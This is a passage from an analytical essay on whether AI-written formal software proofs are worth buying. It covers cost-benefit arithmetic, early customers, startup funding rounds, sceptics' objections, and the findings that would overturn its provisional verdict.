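Whether the proof is worth buying depends on the program. If the program controls $50 million of customers' money, and there is a 1% chance that the proof prevents someone from stealing all of it, the proof is worth $500,000. The company would have been right to refuse it at the old cost and should buy it at the new one. If the program schedules meetings and its bugs will cost $50,000 over its lifetime, the company should refuse the proof at either cost.

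### Who is buying, and who is investing

The first customers fit this arithmetic. Sequent, a London start-up, will start with blockchain smart contracts, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026). These are short programs that control money directly. Inc. Russia reports that chipmakers, including Nvidia, are testing a product from Harmonic. A mistake in a finished chip is very expensive to correct. Amazon already uses verified code in a service for analysing private data, according to Lean (2026).

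These examples show interest, but not what customers will pay. Some of the work also depends on charity. The Beneficial AI Foundation is funding a separate project to verify Signal's messaging software, according to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*.

Investors have noticed the field, and five of its companies have raised about $637 million. Harmonic has raised $295 million in total, according to Inc. Russia. Axiom raised $64 million in October 2025, when it had no revenue, according to Sacra's *Axiom Math*, and another $200 million in March 2026, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports that &Truth, founded in early 2026, raised $70 million in its first round. *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina,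 2026) reports $2.2 million for Sequent, and Theorem has raised $6 million.

Much of that money first went into AI for mathematics. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Harmonic announced its move into software and chip designs only in October 2026. Even so, the order of events suggests that the method was early rather than neglected. The large investments came as models learned to write proofs and the cost fell. Proofs were also becoming more valuable. Metz's *Cyber Defence* points out that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly. An undiscovered bug is therefore more dangerous than it used to be.

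Companies that sell proofs may capture only a small share of the value they create. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whoever wrote it, so a customer can buy from the cheapest supplier without trusting it. Many suppliers could compete, because ordinary coding agents can attempt the work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole theorems to Claude Code, a coding agent not specialised for proofs. &Truth plans to give away its basic libraries, and DeepMind is publishing its Signal proof. A company is more likely to earn a lasting profit from writing specifications that customers trust, because each one requires knowledge of the customer's business.

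Sceptics also doubt how useful a proof is. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, points out that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests still found flaws. He sells a competing product, but his objection fits the evidence on specifications. The leaders of Proofcraft, a verification company, warn that specifications written by AI could give developers a false sense of security.

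### A provisional verdict

Investors aren't neglecting AI-written proofs in general. For short programs whose failures are very expensive, such as encryption code and smart contracts, they have probably just passed break-even, and an ordinary adoption lag would explain why few companies use them. For most other software they are still early, because the specification costs more than the bugs it would prevent.

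Two parts of the field might be neglected. One is tools for writing and checking specifications, since specifications become a larger share of the cost as proofs get cheaper. This is a guess, because it isn't clear how much of the $637 million is going into such tools. The other is verification of free software that millions of people depend on. No single user gains enough to pay for it, so private investors may be right to stay away while governments and charities neglect it.

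A company can test the verdict on its own code by choosing one small component that has caused expensive failures, paying an expert for a month to specify it, and letting agents attempt the proof. At the rates above, the expert would cost about $17,000 and computing perhaps a few thousand dollars more. The company should record the specification hours separately, because they will determine whether the next component is worth verifying.

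Several findings would overturn the verdict:

- If AI-written specifications passed independent audits about 95% of the time, instead of 56%, the human cost would fall sharply and much more software would be worth verifying. If investment then stayed the same for several years, the method would be neglected.
- If specialist firms had profitable customers at full cost but couldn't raise money to serve more of them, the method would already be neglected for those customers.
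- If the start-ups still had only free demonstrations and unpaid trials to show by the end of 2028, then even encryption code and smart contracts were probably early in 2026, and investors had paid too much.
- If attackers kept breaking verified programs through gaps in their specifications, a proof would be worth much less than these calculations assume.
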